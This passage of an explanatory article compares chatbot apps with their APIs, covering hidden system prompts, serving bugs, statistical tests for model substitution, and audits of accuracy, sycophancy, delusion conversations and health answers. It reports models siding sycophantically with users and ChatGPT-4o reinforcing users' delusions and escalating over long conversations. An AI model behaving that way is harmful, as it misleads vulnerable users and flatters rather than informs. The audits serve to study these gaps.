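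The developer who started that thread needed a test with a fixed date and told four models to treat 6 February 2026 as the current date. GPT-5.2 and two Gemini models did so. GPT-5 mini gave the real date, 12 February, with the explanation that it followed the system message over the developer's instruction. Replaying an old ChatGPT prompt with its original date can create the same conflict.

Hidden text can also make the API model look worse than the app. When dmarkin found the wrong knowledge cutoff in GPT-5.4's hidden API prompt, the model was citing that cutoff as a reason not to confirm anything after June 2024. ChatGPT's leaked prompt has the correct cutoff, so the app could score higher than the API on a quiz about events in early 2025, even if both used the same checkpoint.

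OpenAI has since documented some of this. Its guide *Using GPT-5.5* advises developers to leave the date out of their prompts because the model already has the current date in UTC. The guide also lists medium as the default for both verbosity and reasoning effort. It does not include the text that OpenAI adds to prompts, and the GPT-6 guide does not mention a date. Researchers therefore have to check each model, for example by asking for the date in a call that doesn't contain it.

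### Precision, hardware and batching

Two servers with the same checkpoint and settings can compute slightly different probabilities. Computers store numbers with limited precision. In bf16, a 16-bit format common in language models, 1.001 and 1.003 both become exactly 1, while the 32-bit format fp32 stores them as different numbers. Servers also process several users' requests in one batch, and the size of the batch can change the order in which a chip adds numbers, which can slightly change the sum because of rounding.

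Most of these differences are tiny, but they can change which token is chosen when two are almost equally likely. If one server picks "However" and another picks "Yes", the rest of the answer may diverge.

Anthropic runs Claude on chips from Amazon, NVIDIA and Google, and aims for the same quality on all of them. Companies may also change the serving software for only some customers. In February 2026, OpenAI made GPT-5.2 about 40% faster for API customers without changing the weights. From then on, the API and ChatGPT may have been running the same weights on different software.

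A bug outside the model's weights can also change results. On 25 September 2026, three days after releasing GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, OpenAI fixed a bug that had impaired how both models understood images. It advised developers to rerun their evaluations. The announcement mentions the API and Codex but not ChatGPT, so it is unclear whether the app had the bug.

### Three bugs in Claude

The most detailed public account of such faults comes from Anthropic. In August and early September 2025, three overlapping bugs made some of Claude's answers worse:

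| Bug | Start | Models | Amazon and Google platforms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests went to the wrong servers | 5 August | Sonnet 4 | At most 0.18% of requests on Amazon Bedrock; under 0.0004% on Google's Vertex AI |
| Unlikely tokens got high probabilities | 25 August | Opus 4.1, Opus 4, Sonnet 4 | Not affected |
| The most likely token sometimes disappeared | 25 or 26 August | Haiku 3.5, possibly Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 | Not affected |

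The first bug sent short requests to servers that Anthropic had set up for million-token contexts. It initially affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. A routine load-balancing change on 29 August increased that share, which reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. That was almost 90 times the peak on Bedrock, where customers were using a model with the same name.

About 30% of the Claude Code users who were active during this period had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server. Even a low error rate per message can affect that many people. At 0.8%, someone who sends 45 messages has a 30% chance of at least one misrouted message if the errors are independent. These errors were correlated, because a conversation that had reached a wrong server tended to stay there. Repeated runs can therefore share a fault, in which case the usual standard error would be too small.

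The second bug put Thai or Chinese characters into some English answers. The third came from a mismatch in precision. Claude computed its probabilities in bf16, but Google's compiler converted some steps to fp32, so different parts of the program could identify different tokens as most likely. Anthropic had been working around this since December 2024. Rewriting the code and removing the workaround exposed a fault in a shortcut for finding the most likely tokens. The shortcut failed only with certain batch sizes and configurations, so the same prompt could work once and fail the next time.

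Anthropic does not give separate figures for the Claude app, so its account doesn't show how far the app and the API diverged. A researcher using Bedrock could have seen very little of a problem that many of Anthropic's direct customers had. Anthropic's own evaluations also missed it, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. An outside study with a few hundred questions would have had little chance of detecting the problem.

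### Testing whether two samples match

Researchers who can't inspect a server can still compare what comes out of it. In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin developed a test for whether an API serves the model it advertises. Applied to an app and an API, it would work like this:

1. Send the same prompts to both systems several times.
2. For each pair of answers to the same prompt, count the positions at which both have the same character. This count, k, is the kernel, a measure of how similar two answers are.
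3. Compute the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a distance between the two systems.
4. Shuffle the answers and compute a p-value as in Prompt Detective, but count the shuffles in which the distance is at least as large as the real one.

With a and a′ as two answers from the app, and b and b′ as two from the API, the distance is

MMD = E[k(a, a′)] + E[k(b, b′)] − 2E[k(a, b)]

where E is the average over pairs. The distance is large when answers resemble others from the same system more than they resemble answers from the other one.

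For a yes-or-no question, k can be 1 if two answers match and 0 otherwise. If the app answers yes 90% of the time and the API 60%, two app answers match with probability 0.82, two API answers with probability 0.52, and an app answer and an API answer with probability 0.58. The MMD is then 0.82 + 0.52 − 2 × 0.58 = 0.18. It would be zero if both systems answered yes equally often.

This kernel compares answers position by position, so it can overstate or understate the difference between two systems. If an app adds a word to the start of each answer, everything after it shifts, and the distance may be large even though the content is the same. Now suppose one system answers "hold gold" or "sell land" equally often, and another answers "sell gold" or "hold land" equally often. All four words have four letters, so each position has the same mix of characters in both systems, and the distance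 is zero even though the advice is the opposite.

In simulations, Gao and colleagues compared original models with versions they had compressed or watermarked. With about 10 answers to each of 25 prompts, the test's median power (its chance of detecting a real difference) was 77.4%, but power depended heavily on the model. For Gemma-2 9B, the test detected 8-bit compression in 6% of trials, no more often than it raised a false alarm. A result of "no difference" can therefore be weak evidence that two models are the same.

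"Model Equality Testing: Which Model Is This API Serving?" reports tests of 31 API services from nine companies in the summer of 2024, all offering Meta's Llama models. Eleven gave answers that differed from those of the weights Meta had published. Perplexity's version of Llama-3 8B was about as far from the original as GPT-3.5 Turbo was. These results are more than two years old, but the method is still in use.

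Hidden text nearly caused a problem here too, because the standard template for Llama 3.1 inserts the current date. Gao and colleagues noticed that their token counts did not match those reported by the APIs, so they switched to a template without the date. By October, one of the API companies, Together AI, had begun to include the date.

### Later tests

Later methods need fewer queries or detect smaller changes, but many require information that apps don't provide. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) uses the token probabilities that some APIs return, and can detect a single step of additional training. GPT-6 Astra does not return these probabilities.

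*DiFR* (2025) describes the rank-based uniformity test, which takes one answer from the API and typically 100 from a copy of the model on the researcher's computer. It checks where the API's answer ranks among the local ones by probability. If the models are the same, every rank should be equally common. The test works for open models but not for ChatGPT, because nobody outside OpenAI has a copy of its model.

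*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) describes a way to detect model changes from output alone. The method finds "border inputs", prompts on which even a tiny change to the model dramatically alters the answers, and repeats them over time. It costs about a thirtieth as much as the next best output-only method. In principle, a researcher could use it to find the day an app changed. This would work only if the app's date and other changing text did not also alter the answers.

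*API-TAIL* (2026) addresses the case where another model answers only some of the requests, which is closer to ChatGPT's routing. It looks for individual answers that are very unlikely under the advertised model. This helps distinguish substitution from a change of temperature or system prompt, which tends to shift all the answers a little. But computing how likely each answer is again requires access to the model's probabilities.

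### A difference without a cause

Like Prompt Detective, this test can detect a difference between an app and an API without identifying its cause. The app's long system prompt is probably enough to cause a difference, and Gao and colleagues found that a change in temperature alone is also easy to detect.

In the yes-or-no example, suppose the API says yes 70% of the time and the app 84%, so the MMD is 0.04 whatever the cause. The app might run the same weights at a temperature of 0.5, or it might have a system prompt that encourages agreement or a newer checkpoint. A router that sent 47% of requests to a model that always says yes would also produce the 84% figure.

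Looking at several questions helps more than collecting more answers to one. If the API returns yes to a second question only 30% of the time, a temperature of 0.5 would lower that to 16%, but an instruction to be agreeable would presumably raise it. The test combines all the questions into one distance, so the researcher has to look at each question separately to see this pattern.

Comparing each system with itself over time also helps. If the API's answers are the same in May and June but the app's answers differ, something changed on the app's side. That could be a new checkpoint or one new sentence in the system prompt.

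Gao and colleagues had a similar problem on a smaller scale, because a company could legitimately run Llama at either of two precisions. They counted a service as different only if it differed from both. A researcher could likewise compare an app with the API under several candidate prompts and effort levels, and call the app different only if it matches none of them. This test would have less statistical power, but finding a difference would rule out the listed candidates. The difference could still come from a prompt that nobody has leaked or a checkpoint that the API doesn't offer.

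## Measured differences between apps and APIs

Several research teams have given the same inputs to an app and to the closest API model and measured how much the results differed. Their topics ranged from school mathematics to delusions, so the sizes of the differences are hard to compare across studies. It is easier to compare whether the app or the API did better.

### Benchmark scores

The largest comparison is the 2026 audit by Wang and colleagues, which covers seven systems in ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. They used 858 questions selected from six standard benchmarks of reasoning and knowledge, plus samples from three other benchmarks. These three are BBQ, which tests whether a model relies on social stereotypes; AA-Omniscience, which asks expert-level factual questions; and one that measures sycophancy with personal disputes told in two versions. Each system answered every item five times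 in the app and five times through the API, where the system prompt was empty. This produced about 51,000 answers from the apps and about 51,000 from the API.

On average, the API scored 3.4 percentage points higher, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.2 to 5.6. All seven systems did better through the API. The table gives the API's lead in percentage points:

| System | Accuracy | Test-retest agreement | Benchmark with the largest gap |
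|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 Thinking | 4.6 | 5.6 | WinoGrande, 19.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Fast | 4.3 | 1.1 | Sycophancy, 19.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.7 | 1.0 | Sycophancy, 28.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.6 | 0.9 | Sycophancy, 10.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2.4 | 0.7 | Sycophancy, 11.0 |
| GPT 5.3 Instant | 2.4 | 3.9 | TruthfulQA, 8.7 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Thinking | 1.9 | 1.6 | Sycophancy, 7.8 |

The difference was largest for Claude Haiku 4.5, which sided with the user in both versions of a dispute 27% of the time through the API and 56% of the time in the app. Testing Haiku's sycophancy only through the API would have underestimated its rate in the app by about half.

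Sycophancy also accounts for much of the overall average gap. Its gap was 11.9 points across the seven systems, compared with a mean of 2.4 for the other eight benchmarks. A program scored sycophancy by looking for a verdict in the first 150 characters of each answer. A hand check found no errors, but it covered only 40 answers to the reversed stories. Haiku's app answers alone had about 56 sycophantic pairs in each run.

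The 3.4 points come from a mixed-effects model, a regression that allows for groups of related answers. Each question received 70 answers (seven systems, app and API, five runs). These are not 70 independent pieces of evidence, because an easy question is easy for every system. The model describes each answer as

y = β₀ + β₁x + (γ₀ + γ₁x) + u + v + ε

Here y is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and x is 1 for the API and 0 for the app. β₀ is the average score in the app, and β₁ is the average gap between the API and the app. The two γ terms adjust the score and the gap for each benchmark. u adjusts for how good the system is, v adjusts for how easy the question is, and ε is the remaining variation.

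The model treats the nine benchmarks as a sample from a larger set because the gap can vary between them, and this widens the interval. Wang and colleagues also used a second method, which resamples the questions but keeps the nine benchmarks fixed, and found a gap of 3.2 points with an interval of 2.8 to 3.6. This narrower interval describes the gap on these nine benchmarks, so the wider one is better for predicting the gap on a tenth. Neither interval is a good guide to the gap for an eighth chatbot, because the model has no term that lets the gap vary between systems.

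Wang and colleagues also tested every combination of system and benchmark separately. Of the 63 gaps, 42 were statistically significant after a correction for running many tests, and the API was ahead in 40 of those. In the other two, GPT 5.3 Instant did better in ChatGPT, once on BBQ and once on HellaSwag, a sentence-completion test.

Some of the 42 gaps are small. Claude Sonnet's gap on ARC, a set of science questions, is 0.8 points, or about one question out of 145. It is statistically significant because Sonnet gave nearly the same answers in all five runs, and the test counts one question that the app always misses as five pieces of evidence. The gap is real for that question but might not appear in another set of 145 science questions.

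### Rankings and model versions

Companies and users often care more about which model comes first than about its score. Wang and colleagues ranked the seven systems by their API scores and again by their app scores. The Spearman correlation between the two rankings, which is 1 if the order is the same and 0 if the two orders are unrelated, averaged 0.52 over the nine benchmarks.

The correlation was 0.96 on AA-Omniscience, where scores ranged from about 12% to 63%, and 0.07 on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics. All seven API scores on GSM8K were between 97.9% and 99.1%, a difference of less than three questions. With scores this close, two sets of API runs might also have ranked the systems differently, so the low correlation is weak evidence about the apps. On WinoGrande, a test of which of two words fits a sentence, Sonnet led Haiku by 5.1 points through the API but trailed it by 0.7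 in the app. This reversal is more informative than the GSM8K result.

The audit's abstract misleadingly compares moving from the API to the app with downgrading a full model version. Wang and colleagues found an average absolute difference of 4.5 points between GPT 5.3 Instant and GPT 5.4 Instant, which is close to the gap between the API and the app for GPT 5.4 Thinking. But the newer Instant model scored lower on eight of the nine benchmarks, so going back to GPT 5.3 would have raised most scores.

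GPT 5.4 Thinking also had an odd 19-point gap on WinoGrande, scoring 94% through the API and 75% in the app. Less reasoning in the app would not fully explain the gap, since GPT 5.4 still scored 85% through the API with reasoning turned off. The gap varied greatly between the five runs, with a standard deviation of about 11 points, so its cause may have affected only some of them.

### Agreement between repeated runs

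Two runs of the same question were both right or both wrong 96.9% of the time through the API and 94.8% in the apps. The gap is 2.1 points, with an interval of 1.8 to 2.4. The two ChatGPT systems account for nearly two-thirds of it, and the gap averages 1.1 points across the other five systems.

Differences between accounts may partly explain the lower agreement. Wang and colleagues rotated the runs among several accounts, five of them for ChatGPT. In a separate check with BBQ, one of three ChatGPT accounts scored about 3 points below the other two. This could be chance (p = 0.08). But if OpenAI was testing different versions on different accounts, agreement would fall even if each account's own answers never changed.

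Encarnación, Behzad and colleagues seem to find the opposite in *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026). They ran BBQ and SafetyBench, a set of safety questions, through an API and a chat interface, and compared the meaning of the answers by cosine similarity. The similarity between repeated answers was 0.863 in the chat interface and 0.802 through the API, but only 0.626 between API and chat answers.

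The two findings are compatible because the measures differ. Wang and colleagues counted whether the chosen answer was right. Encarnación and colleagues compared whole texts, and two explanations of the same question can be similar even if they end with different choices. Format also affects the 0.626, because the API sometimes returned only the chosen option, which has little in common with the explanations that the chat interface almost always added. A study that scores only the choice could miss large differences in what users experience.

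### Long conversations about delusions

Kirgis and colleagues tested 20-turn conversations rather than short benchmark questions with a right answer. They ran ChatGPT-4o and ChatGPT-5 each in the app and through the API, and used the same 14 opening messages in all four conditions, for a total of 56 conversations. One message asks whether to schedule tasks during five minutes in which the clocks line up, and another asks for help to expose a staged release of UFO evidence. After the opening message, Kimi K2, an open model, played a trusting user who could be led into delusional thinking.

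Two research assistants graded every reply for four good behaviors, such as pushing back, and four bad ones, such as treating a delusion as true. Each instance counted for 1 to 3 points depending on its strength. The average points per turn were:

| Behavior | ChatGPT-4o, API | ChatGPT-4o, app | ChatGPT-5, API | ChatGPT-5, app |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All bad behaviors | 12.70 | 7.40 | 1.95 | 2.26 |
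| All good behaviors | 0.29 | 2.39 | 5.05 | 3.22 |
| Reinforcing delusions | 6.59 | 3.57 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| Referring the user to help | 0.02 | 0.81 | 1.50 | 0.85 |

ChatGPT-4o behaved much better in the app, and ChatGPT-5 behaved somewhat better through the API, though the evidence for ChatGPT-5 is weaker. Assuming the conditions are independent, the difference in bad behaviors is about 2.7 standard errors for ChatGPT-4o and 0.4 for ChatGPT-5. ChatGPT-5's difference in good behaviors is about 1.8 standard errors, which is suggestive but could be chance.

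The fortyfold difference in referrals to help is the ratio of 0.81 to 0.02. Because 0.02 is so close to zero, rounding alone means the ratio could be anywhere from 32 to 54. The app's figure of 0.81 is also uncertain, with a standard error of 0.37. A safer conclusion is that ChatGPT-4o sometimes referred this user to help when used in the app but almost never when used through the API.

The gap also depended on the length of the conversation. At first, ChatGPT-4o reinforced delusions and escalated much more through the API than in the app, but the two converged after about turn 15. In the app, its referrals to help peaked at turn 4 and then declined. One research assistant noted that it calmed the user for about five turns, then began to escalate rapidly. A five-turn test would have made the app look safer than it was for someone who kept talking.

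Only the opening messages were identical in the app and the API. Kimi K2 wrote each later message in response to the previous reply, so one reassuring answer at turn 2 could change the rest of the conversation. The figures in the table include these effects. This is realistic, but turns in the same conversation depend on each other, so each condition has only 14 independent samples, however many turns each conversation has.

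The two assistants' scores agreed modestly, with a correlation of 0.41 across all behaviors. Each assistant agreed more closely with GPT-5, which graded the same replies, than with the other assistant. The correlation was 0.68 for referrals to help and 0.09 for harmful advice, so the table's most striking row, referrals, is also its most reliable. The assistants knew which condition they were grading because they had pasted the messages into ChatGPT themselves. This probably did not create the main result, since GPT-5's grades led to the same conclusions.

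### Form and content of health answers

Pu and colleagues tested two of the same ChatGPT models as Wang and colleagues, in April 2026, with 50 questions that patients had posted on a medical website. They examined both the presentation of the answers and their clinical content. Presentation differed more:

| Feature | GPT-5.3, API | GPT-5.3, ChatGPT | GPT-5.4, API | GPT-5.4, ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
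| Length in words | 268 | 377 | 425 | 451 |
| School grade needed to read it | 8.9 | 8.0 | 10.9 | 11.8 |
| List items per 100 words | 4.1 | 6.4 | 1.7 | 0.4 |
| Answers that ask for more information | 54% | 76% | 77% | 52% |
| Answers with "I can't" or "I cannot" | 10% | 6% | 42% | 25% |

With GPT-5.3, the app's responses were easier to read and contained more lists and questions than the API's. With GPT-5.4, all three differences reversed.

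The reversal could come from reasoning or search rather than the model version, because Pu and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 with extended thinking and web search, and GPT-5.3 through the API with neither. Wang and colleagues also found a reversal between these two models, without search. On BBQ, GPT 5.3 Instant did better in the app and GPT 5.4 Thinking did better through the API. This makes search a less likely explanation for reversals in general, but reasoning remains possible.

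In ChatGPT, GPT-5.4 showed a short preamble about how it would approach the question. Its answers there were 26 words longer than the API's if the preamble is counted, but 45 words shorter if it is not.

To compare clinical content, Pu and colleagues listed the conditions, tests, treatments and referrals that each answer added to the patient's question. They measured overlap as the number of items two answers shared, divided by the number of distinct items across both. For GPT-5.3, overlap averaged 0.65 between two answers from the same source and 0.62 between an answer from ChatGPT and one from the API. This difference is small compared with the variation between repeated runs. Pu and colleagues found no significant difference in the level of care that answers named, such as self-care or an emergency department.

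This is reassuring, but overlap is a limited measure. Two answers can mention the same conditions but disagree about which is likely, and an answer that advises against going to the emergency department presumably still mentions it. The study did not test which answers were medically correct.

The cited web pages differed more. Two GPT-5.4 answers from the same source shared about 17% of their cited pages, and answers from different sources shared 11%. API results are therefore a poor guide to which pages ChatGPT cites, but even a second ChatGPT answer would mostly cite different pages.

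ChatGPT Health was closer to ordinary ChatGPT than to the API. It asked for more information in 91% of its answers and used "I can't" or "I cannot" in fewer than 1%. Pu and colleagues collected these answers in August, almost four months after the rest, so an undocumented change to GPT-5.3 could also have affected the results. They did not adjust their p-values for the number of tests. The main differences in form (p < 0.001) would remain significant after adjustment, but some weaker ones, such as the difference in "I can't" statements between ChatGPT Health and the API (p = 0.047), would not.

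### Gaps that changed within months

The gap between an app and its API can change because either one changes. Kirgis and colleagues compared their October 2025 results for the API model `gpt-5-chat-latest` with results from August 2025. The August conversations came from SpiralBench, the benchmark that also supplied their opening messages. In August, the model showed about ten times as much bad behavior as good. In October, the ratio was roughly reversed.

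Like `chat-latest`, `gpt-5-chat-latest` is an alias, so the model behind it could change. If Kirgis and colleagues had compared their October app conversations with the August API results, they would have concluded that the ChatGPT-5 app was far safer than the API. Compared with the October API results, the app looks slightly less safe.

Only GPT-5 graded both sets of conversations, and a different team ran the August ones, so the procedure may have differed. This is less likely to be the explanation because ChatGPT-4o's results hardly changed between the same two dates.

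Scarso, Noronha de Almeida and Pina (2026), in *Opaque Epistemic Mediation*, found a change in Grok 4 on the app's side. They asked chatbots to rate the scientific reliability of an ethnonationalist claim, presented as evolutionary biology, from 0 to 100. In late October 2025, Grok 4 on the web gave ratings between 10 and 92, averaging 33. Less than two weeks later, it consistently gave about 71. The API average was 24.8 both times.

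Scarso and colleagues call this a silent patch and note that on 7 November, Elon Musk reposted a message about an update to Grok's system prompts. xAI was still updating its public prompt repository that month, so the repository's history may show the change. A change of model could also explain the rise. Later that month, Grok 4 Fast rated the claim exactly 70 in every API run, while Grok 4's ratings averaged 24. The website's ratings would have risen similarly if it had begun using a Fast model under the old name.

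By February 2026, Grok 4.1 Fast had the largest gap in the study. It gave the claim an average of 75 through the API and 5.5 on the web, where it answered 0 in 13 of 15 runs and 40 and 42 in the other two. In November it had averaged 75 through the API and 72 on the web. The zeros may be a malfunction rather than a judgment, since in one run Grok answered 40 and then added a 0.

Other models had smaller gaps in both directions. Gemini 3 Pro averaged 15 through the API and 36 on the web, while GPT-5.2 gave about 20 on both. Claude Opus 4.1 refused to rate the claim in all 15 web runs but gave it 25 every time through the API. GPT-5.1 Chat sometimes refused through the API.

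Sampling settings could explain some of these gaps. Scarso and colleagues set the API's temperature to 0, which makes a model nearly always give its most likely answer, but they could not set the temperature on the web. Gemini's web ratings ranged from 15 to 60, so its most likely answer there could also have been 15, with higher ratings in other runs raising the average. Temperature cannot plausibly explain Grok's zeros, which are far outside the API's range of 70 to 80.

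The study used one wording of one claim and about 15 web runs per model. That is enough to show that a large gap can appear within three months, but not to estimate the usual size of the gap between Grok's website and its API.

### Getting answers out of an app

These studies differ in scale mainly because collecting answers from an app is slow. Kirgis and colleagues obtained 560 replies from ChatGPT by copying and pasting, and Pu and colleagues collected 426 by hand. Wang and colleagues automated a browser and collected about 51,000:

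1. A person logged in to each account at the start of a run.
2. For each question, the software opened a new chat, selected the model again and typed the question into the message box.
3. It checked the page twice a second and waited for two signs that the answer was complete.
4. It saved the whole page and extracted the answer later, without buttons, citations and labels.

Wang and colleagues sent at most 150 messages every three hours. At that rate, the 7,290 answers for one system would take about six days without a break. Each app session also waited for the API, so changes over time were less likely to distort the comparison.

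Automating the apps may violate the companies' terms, and an app may block a browser that seems automated or treat it differently. Wang and colleagues ended a session when an app blocked it, but they could not have noticed if an app had given automated sessions a different model.

Manual collection can also change what the model receives or what researchers record, including the measured length of an answer. Wang and colleagues typed their questions because one app turned long pasted texts into file attachments. Pu and colleagues found that ChatGPT's copy button left out GPT-5.4's preamble, so they selected the full text by hand.

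Kirgis and colleagues reached OpenAI's models indirectly, through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' APIs. Scarso and colleagues also tried OpenRouter but stopped using it because the ratings they obtained through it differed by up to 10 points from those obtained through the companies' own APIs. OpenRouter could therefore have contributed to the gap for ChatGPT-4o, although a difference that large would be surprising.

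### The direction of the gap

All of these studies found gaps between the app and the API, but the direction varied. The API did better on most of Wang and colleagues' benchmarks. In conversations about delusions, the app was safer than the API for ChatGPT-4o and perhaps less safe for ChatGPT-5. The gap in health answers reversed between GPT-5.3 and GPT-5.4, and the direction of the gap in ratings of the pseudo-scientific claim differed between companies.

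Six of the seven systems in Wang and colleagues' audit were more sycophantic in the app than through the API, so apps can't be assumed to be safer because companies add safeguards to them. The API doesn't necessarily give a clearer view of the model's faults either. For ChatGPT-4o, API tests greatly overstated the faults that users met at the start of a conversation.

Researchers also cannot correct API results by subtracting an average gap. In Wang and colleagues' audit, subtracting the average gap of 3.4 points from every API score would move 28 of the 63 scores further from the app's score, because in those cases the gap was much smaller or the app scored higher. The correction would probably do worse with a new model or a different kind of question, since here the average was calculated from the same scores it was used to correct.

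### The same name on both sides

None of these studies could confirm that the app and the API used the same checkpoint, so some of the measured gap may be a difference between two models. API results fail to describe the app either way, but the distinction matters for a replay, because using the app's system prompt can't compensate for different weights. Wang and colleagues found that neither leaked prompts nor other API settings reliably removed the gap. Either different weights or incomplete prompts could explain this result.

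In the main experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 93% on BBQ in the app. When the researchers repeated the test on three accounts to look for differences between accounts, it scored 84% on all three. This nine-point drop is a concern because it is six times the app-API gap the paper reports for Sonnet on this benchmark. Haiku also scored about 84% in the app, so the repeat may have used Haiku by mistake, or the app may have served a different model from the one selected. The paper does not explain the discrepancy.

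The paper also gives two conflicting accounts of the BBQ procedure. The main text describes a fresh chat for every question, but an appendix describes a single session for all 200, in which later questions would have followed earlier questions and answers. Fresh chats gave nearly the same scores in a further test of Haiku and GPT 5.3 Instant, so the difference probably matters little for BBQ. The paper has no such test for the sycophancy questions, where an earlier answer could more easily influence a later one.

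The match between app and API is weakest in a comparison of personality tests. In *Is your LLM an Agressive Narcissist with Depression?*, Fedorinina, Fattakhova and colleagues (2026) gave 11 psychological questionnaires in Russian to 22 models through APIs. Fifteen volunteers gave the same questionnaires to the chatbots they normally used. Fedorinina and colleagues report in a short appendix that models were less hostile through the API than in the apps. This surprised them because they expected the apps to have stronger safeguards.

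The finding is weak evidence. The appendix compares what it calls the same seven models, but two of them, Qwen3-Max and GPT-5-mini, are missing from the study's list of API models. Another is named GPT-5.6-Luna in some places and GPT-6-Luna, a different model, in others. The volunteers used their own accounts in apps with memory, so their personal histories could have affected the answers. The API models were also told to give the first answer that came to mind, while the chatbots in the apps were told to give an accurate answer that matched their state. Any of these differences could change a hostility score even if the app itself had no effect.

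## Replaying app prompts through an API

If a hidden system prompt causes a gap between an app and its API, sending that prompt through the API should close the gap. Wang and colleagues tested this in their 2026 audit, and other researchers and companies have replayed prompts for their own purposes. How much a replay shows depends partly on its setup.

### The steps of a replay

Suppose a researcher wants to know why Claude Opus 4.7 sides with users more often in the app than through the API. The replay has seven steps:

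1. Choose a dated text. Anthropic published a core prompt for Opus 4.7 on 16 April 2026. The app answers should come from chats with web search off, from the period before the next version.
2. Fill in the date. The right value is the date of the app chats, even if the replay takes place months later.
3. Put the text in the system field. The user message should contain only the test question, exactly as typed in the app.
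4. Decide about tools. This prompt refers to `tool_search`, so the researcher can supply a dummy version or leave it out and check the answers for attempted calls.
5. Match the model and its settings. Reasoning should be on if it is on in the app, and the length limit should be high enough that no answer is cut off.
6. Run every question several times in the app, in the replay and in a bare API call, always in a new conversation and at about the same time.
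7. Score all the answers in the same way and compare the three results.

Without tools, the request for one question looks like this:

```json
{
  "model": "claude-opus-4-7",
  "max_tokens": 4096,
  "system": "[the published text, with the date filled in]",
  "messages": [
    {"role": "user", "content": "[the test question]"}
  ]
}
```

The bare API call, made without the app's prompt, is easy to forget. If the replay and the app give the same result, only the bare call can show whether the API's result differed from the app's before the prompt was added.

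### Five systems with circulated prompts

Wang and colleagues ran replays on all nine of their benchmarks for five systems: Gemini 3 Flash Fast, both ChatGPT models, and Claude's Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. They added publicly circulating system prompts to the API queries and changed nothing else. They describe these five as the systems with public prompts, but Anthropic has also published prompts for Claude Haiku 4.5. The replays therefore did not test the largest gap in the audit, Haiku's 28 points on sycophancy.

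The prompts made the models less consistent. Test-retest agreement fell from 97.2% in the bare API to 95.4% in the replay, close to the apps' 94.8%. The mean absolute gap in accuracy between the API and the apps, which ignores which of the two did better, went from 6.5 to 6.4 points, a change well within chance (p = 0.94).

Without the prompts, the gap between the API and the app was significant in 25 of the 45 combinations of system and benchmark. With the prompts, it was significant in 22 by the same standard, as ten gaps stopped being significant and seven others became significant.

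The overall change was small, but some combinations changed a lot in each direction. The replay came closer to the app in 28 combinations and moved further away in 17. The 45 gaps that Wang and colleagues list average 3.8 points without the prompts and 4.2 with them, so the paper's overall figures of 6.5 and 6.4 were presumably calculated in some other way, such as question by question. Neither calculation shows a meaningful improvement.

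The average signed difference from the app across the 45 combinations was +3.4 points for the bare API and only +0.5 points for the replay. The replay scored too high on some benchmarks and too low on others, and most of these errors cancelled out in the average. A researcher who looked only at these averages would wrongly conclude that the prompts had closed almost 90% of the gap.

### Why similar agreement is not equality

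For test-retest agreement, the replay differed from the apps by 0.5 points, compared with an original difference of 2.4 points. The remaining difference is not significant (p = 0.41), but this does not establish that the replay matched the apps. The p-value implies a standard error of about 0.6 points and a 95% interval from about −0.7 to 1.7, so the data are compatible with a perfect match but also with a replay that left 70% of the original difference in place.

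To show that two conditions are equivalent, a researcher has to set in advance the largest difference that would be unimportant, then show that the whole interval lies within that limit. This replay would fail that test with a limit of 1 point.

Almost any disturbance would also have moved agreement in the right direction, because it started so close to 100%. If a model gets a question right with probability q, two runs agree with probability

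q² + (1 − q)²

Agreement is 100% for a question the model always gets right, but 68% if a new prompt makes it miss the question one time in five. An irrelevant text of the same length, such as one about gardening, might reduce agreement just as much as the correct system prompt. Wang and colleagues do not report a control that tests this.

### The share of a gap closed

For a single benchmark, the effect of a replay can be expressed as a share of the original gap:

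share closed = (API − replay) / (API − app)

The share is 0 if the prompt changes nothing and 100% if the replay scores the same as the app. A share above 100% means that the replay overshot the app's score, and a negative share means that it moved in the wrong direction. Here are some examples from the audit, where a higher sycophancy score means less sycophancy:

| System and benchmark | API | Replay | App | Share closed |
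|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash Fast, WinoGrande | 97.0 | 92.2 | 92.0 | 96% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Fast, AA-Omniscience | 63.1 | 55.5 | 53.3 | 78% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Fast, sycophancy | 85.8 | 55.9 | 66.8 | 157% |
| GPT 5.4 Thinking, sycophancy | 84.8 | 73.4 | 75.6 | 124% |
| GPT 5.4 Thinking, WinoGrande | 94.0 | 92.6 | 75.0 | 7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, sycophancy | 77.0 | 75.9 | 66.2 | 10% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, sycophancy | 79.2 | 88.0 | 68.1 | −79% |

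Gemini's results on WinoGrande and AA-Omniscience are the best evidence that a system prompt can account for most of a gap between the app and the API. But on sycophancy, the prompt made Gemini's API model side with users much more often than the app does. The Gemini prompt that leaked in May 2026 includes an instruction to validate users' emotions, which could explain this result if the replay used a similar prompt. The app may have other instructions that limit sycophancy, or it may use a different checkpoint that responds less strongly to the same prompt.

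Replaying the prompt through the API made Claude Opus 4.6 less sycophantic, although the app is more sycophantic than the bare API. Anthropic's April prompt for the next model, Opus 4.7, includes an instruction to be willing to push back on users. A similar line in the Opus 4.6 prompt would explain the replay's result but make the app's result more puzzling. If the replayed text was accurate, something else in the app must have both offset the prompt's effect and produced the original gap, a total of about 20 points.

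The measure is unreliable when the original gap is small. Opus scored 97.9% on school mathematics through the API, 99.0% in the replay and 97.8% in the app, so the share closed is −1,100%. If the three scores are independent and each has a standard error of σ, the standard error of the share S is approximately

σ · √((1 − S)² + 1 + S²) / |API − app|

With σ at 1 point, Gemini's 78% on AA-Omniscience has a standard error of 13 percentage points, so the true share could easily be from about half to all of the gap. If the gap were 1 point, the standard error would be ten times as large. It therefore makes sense to calculate the share only for gaps several times larger than the noise, and to report the three scores with it.

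### The fall on HellaSwag

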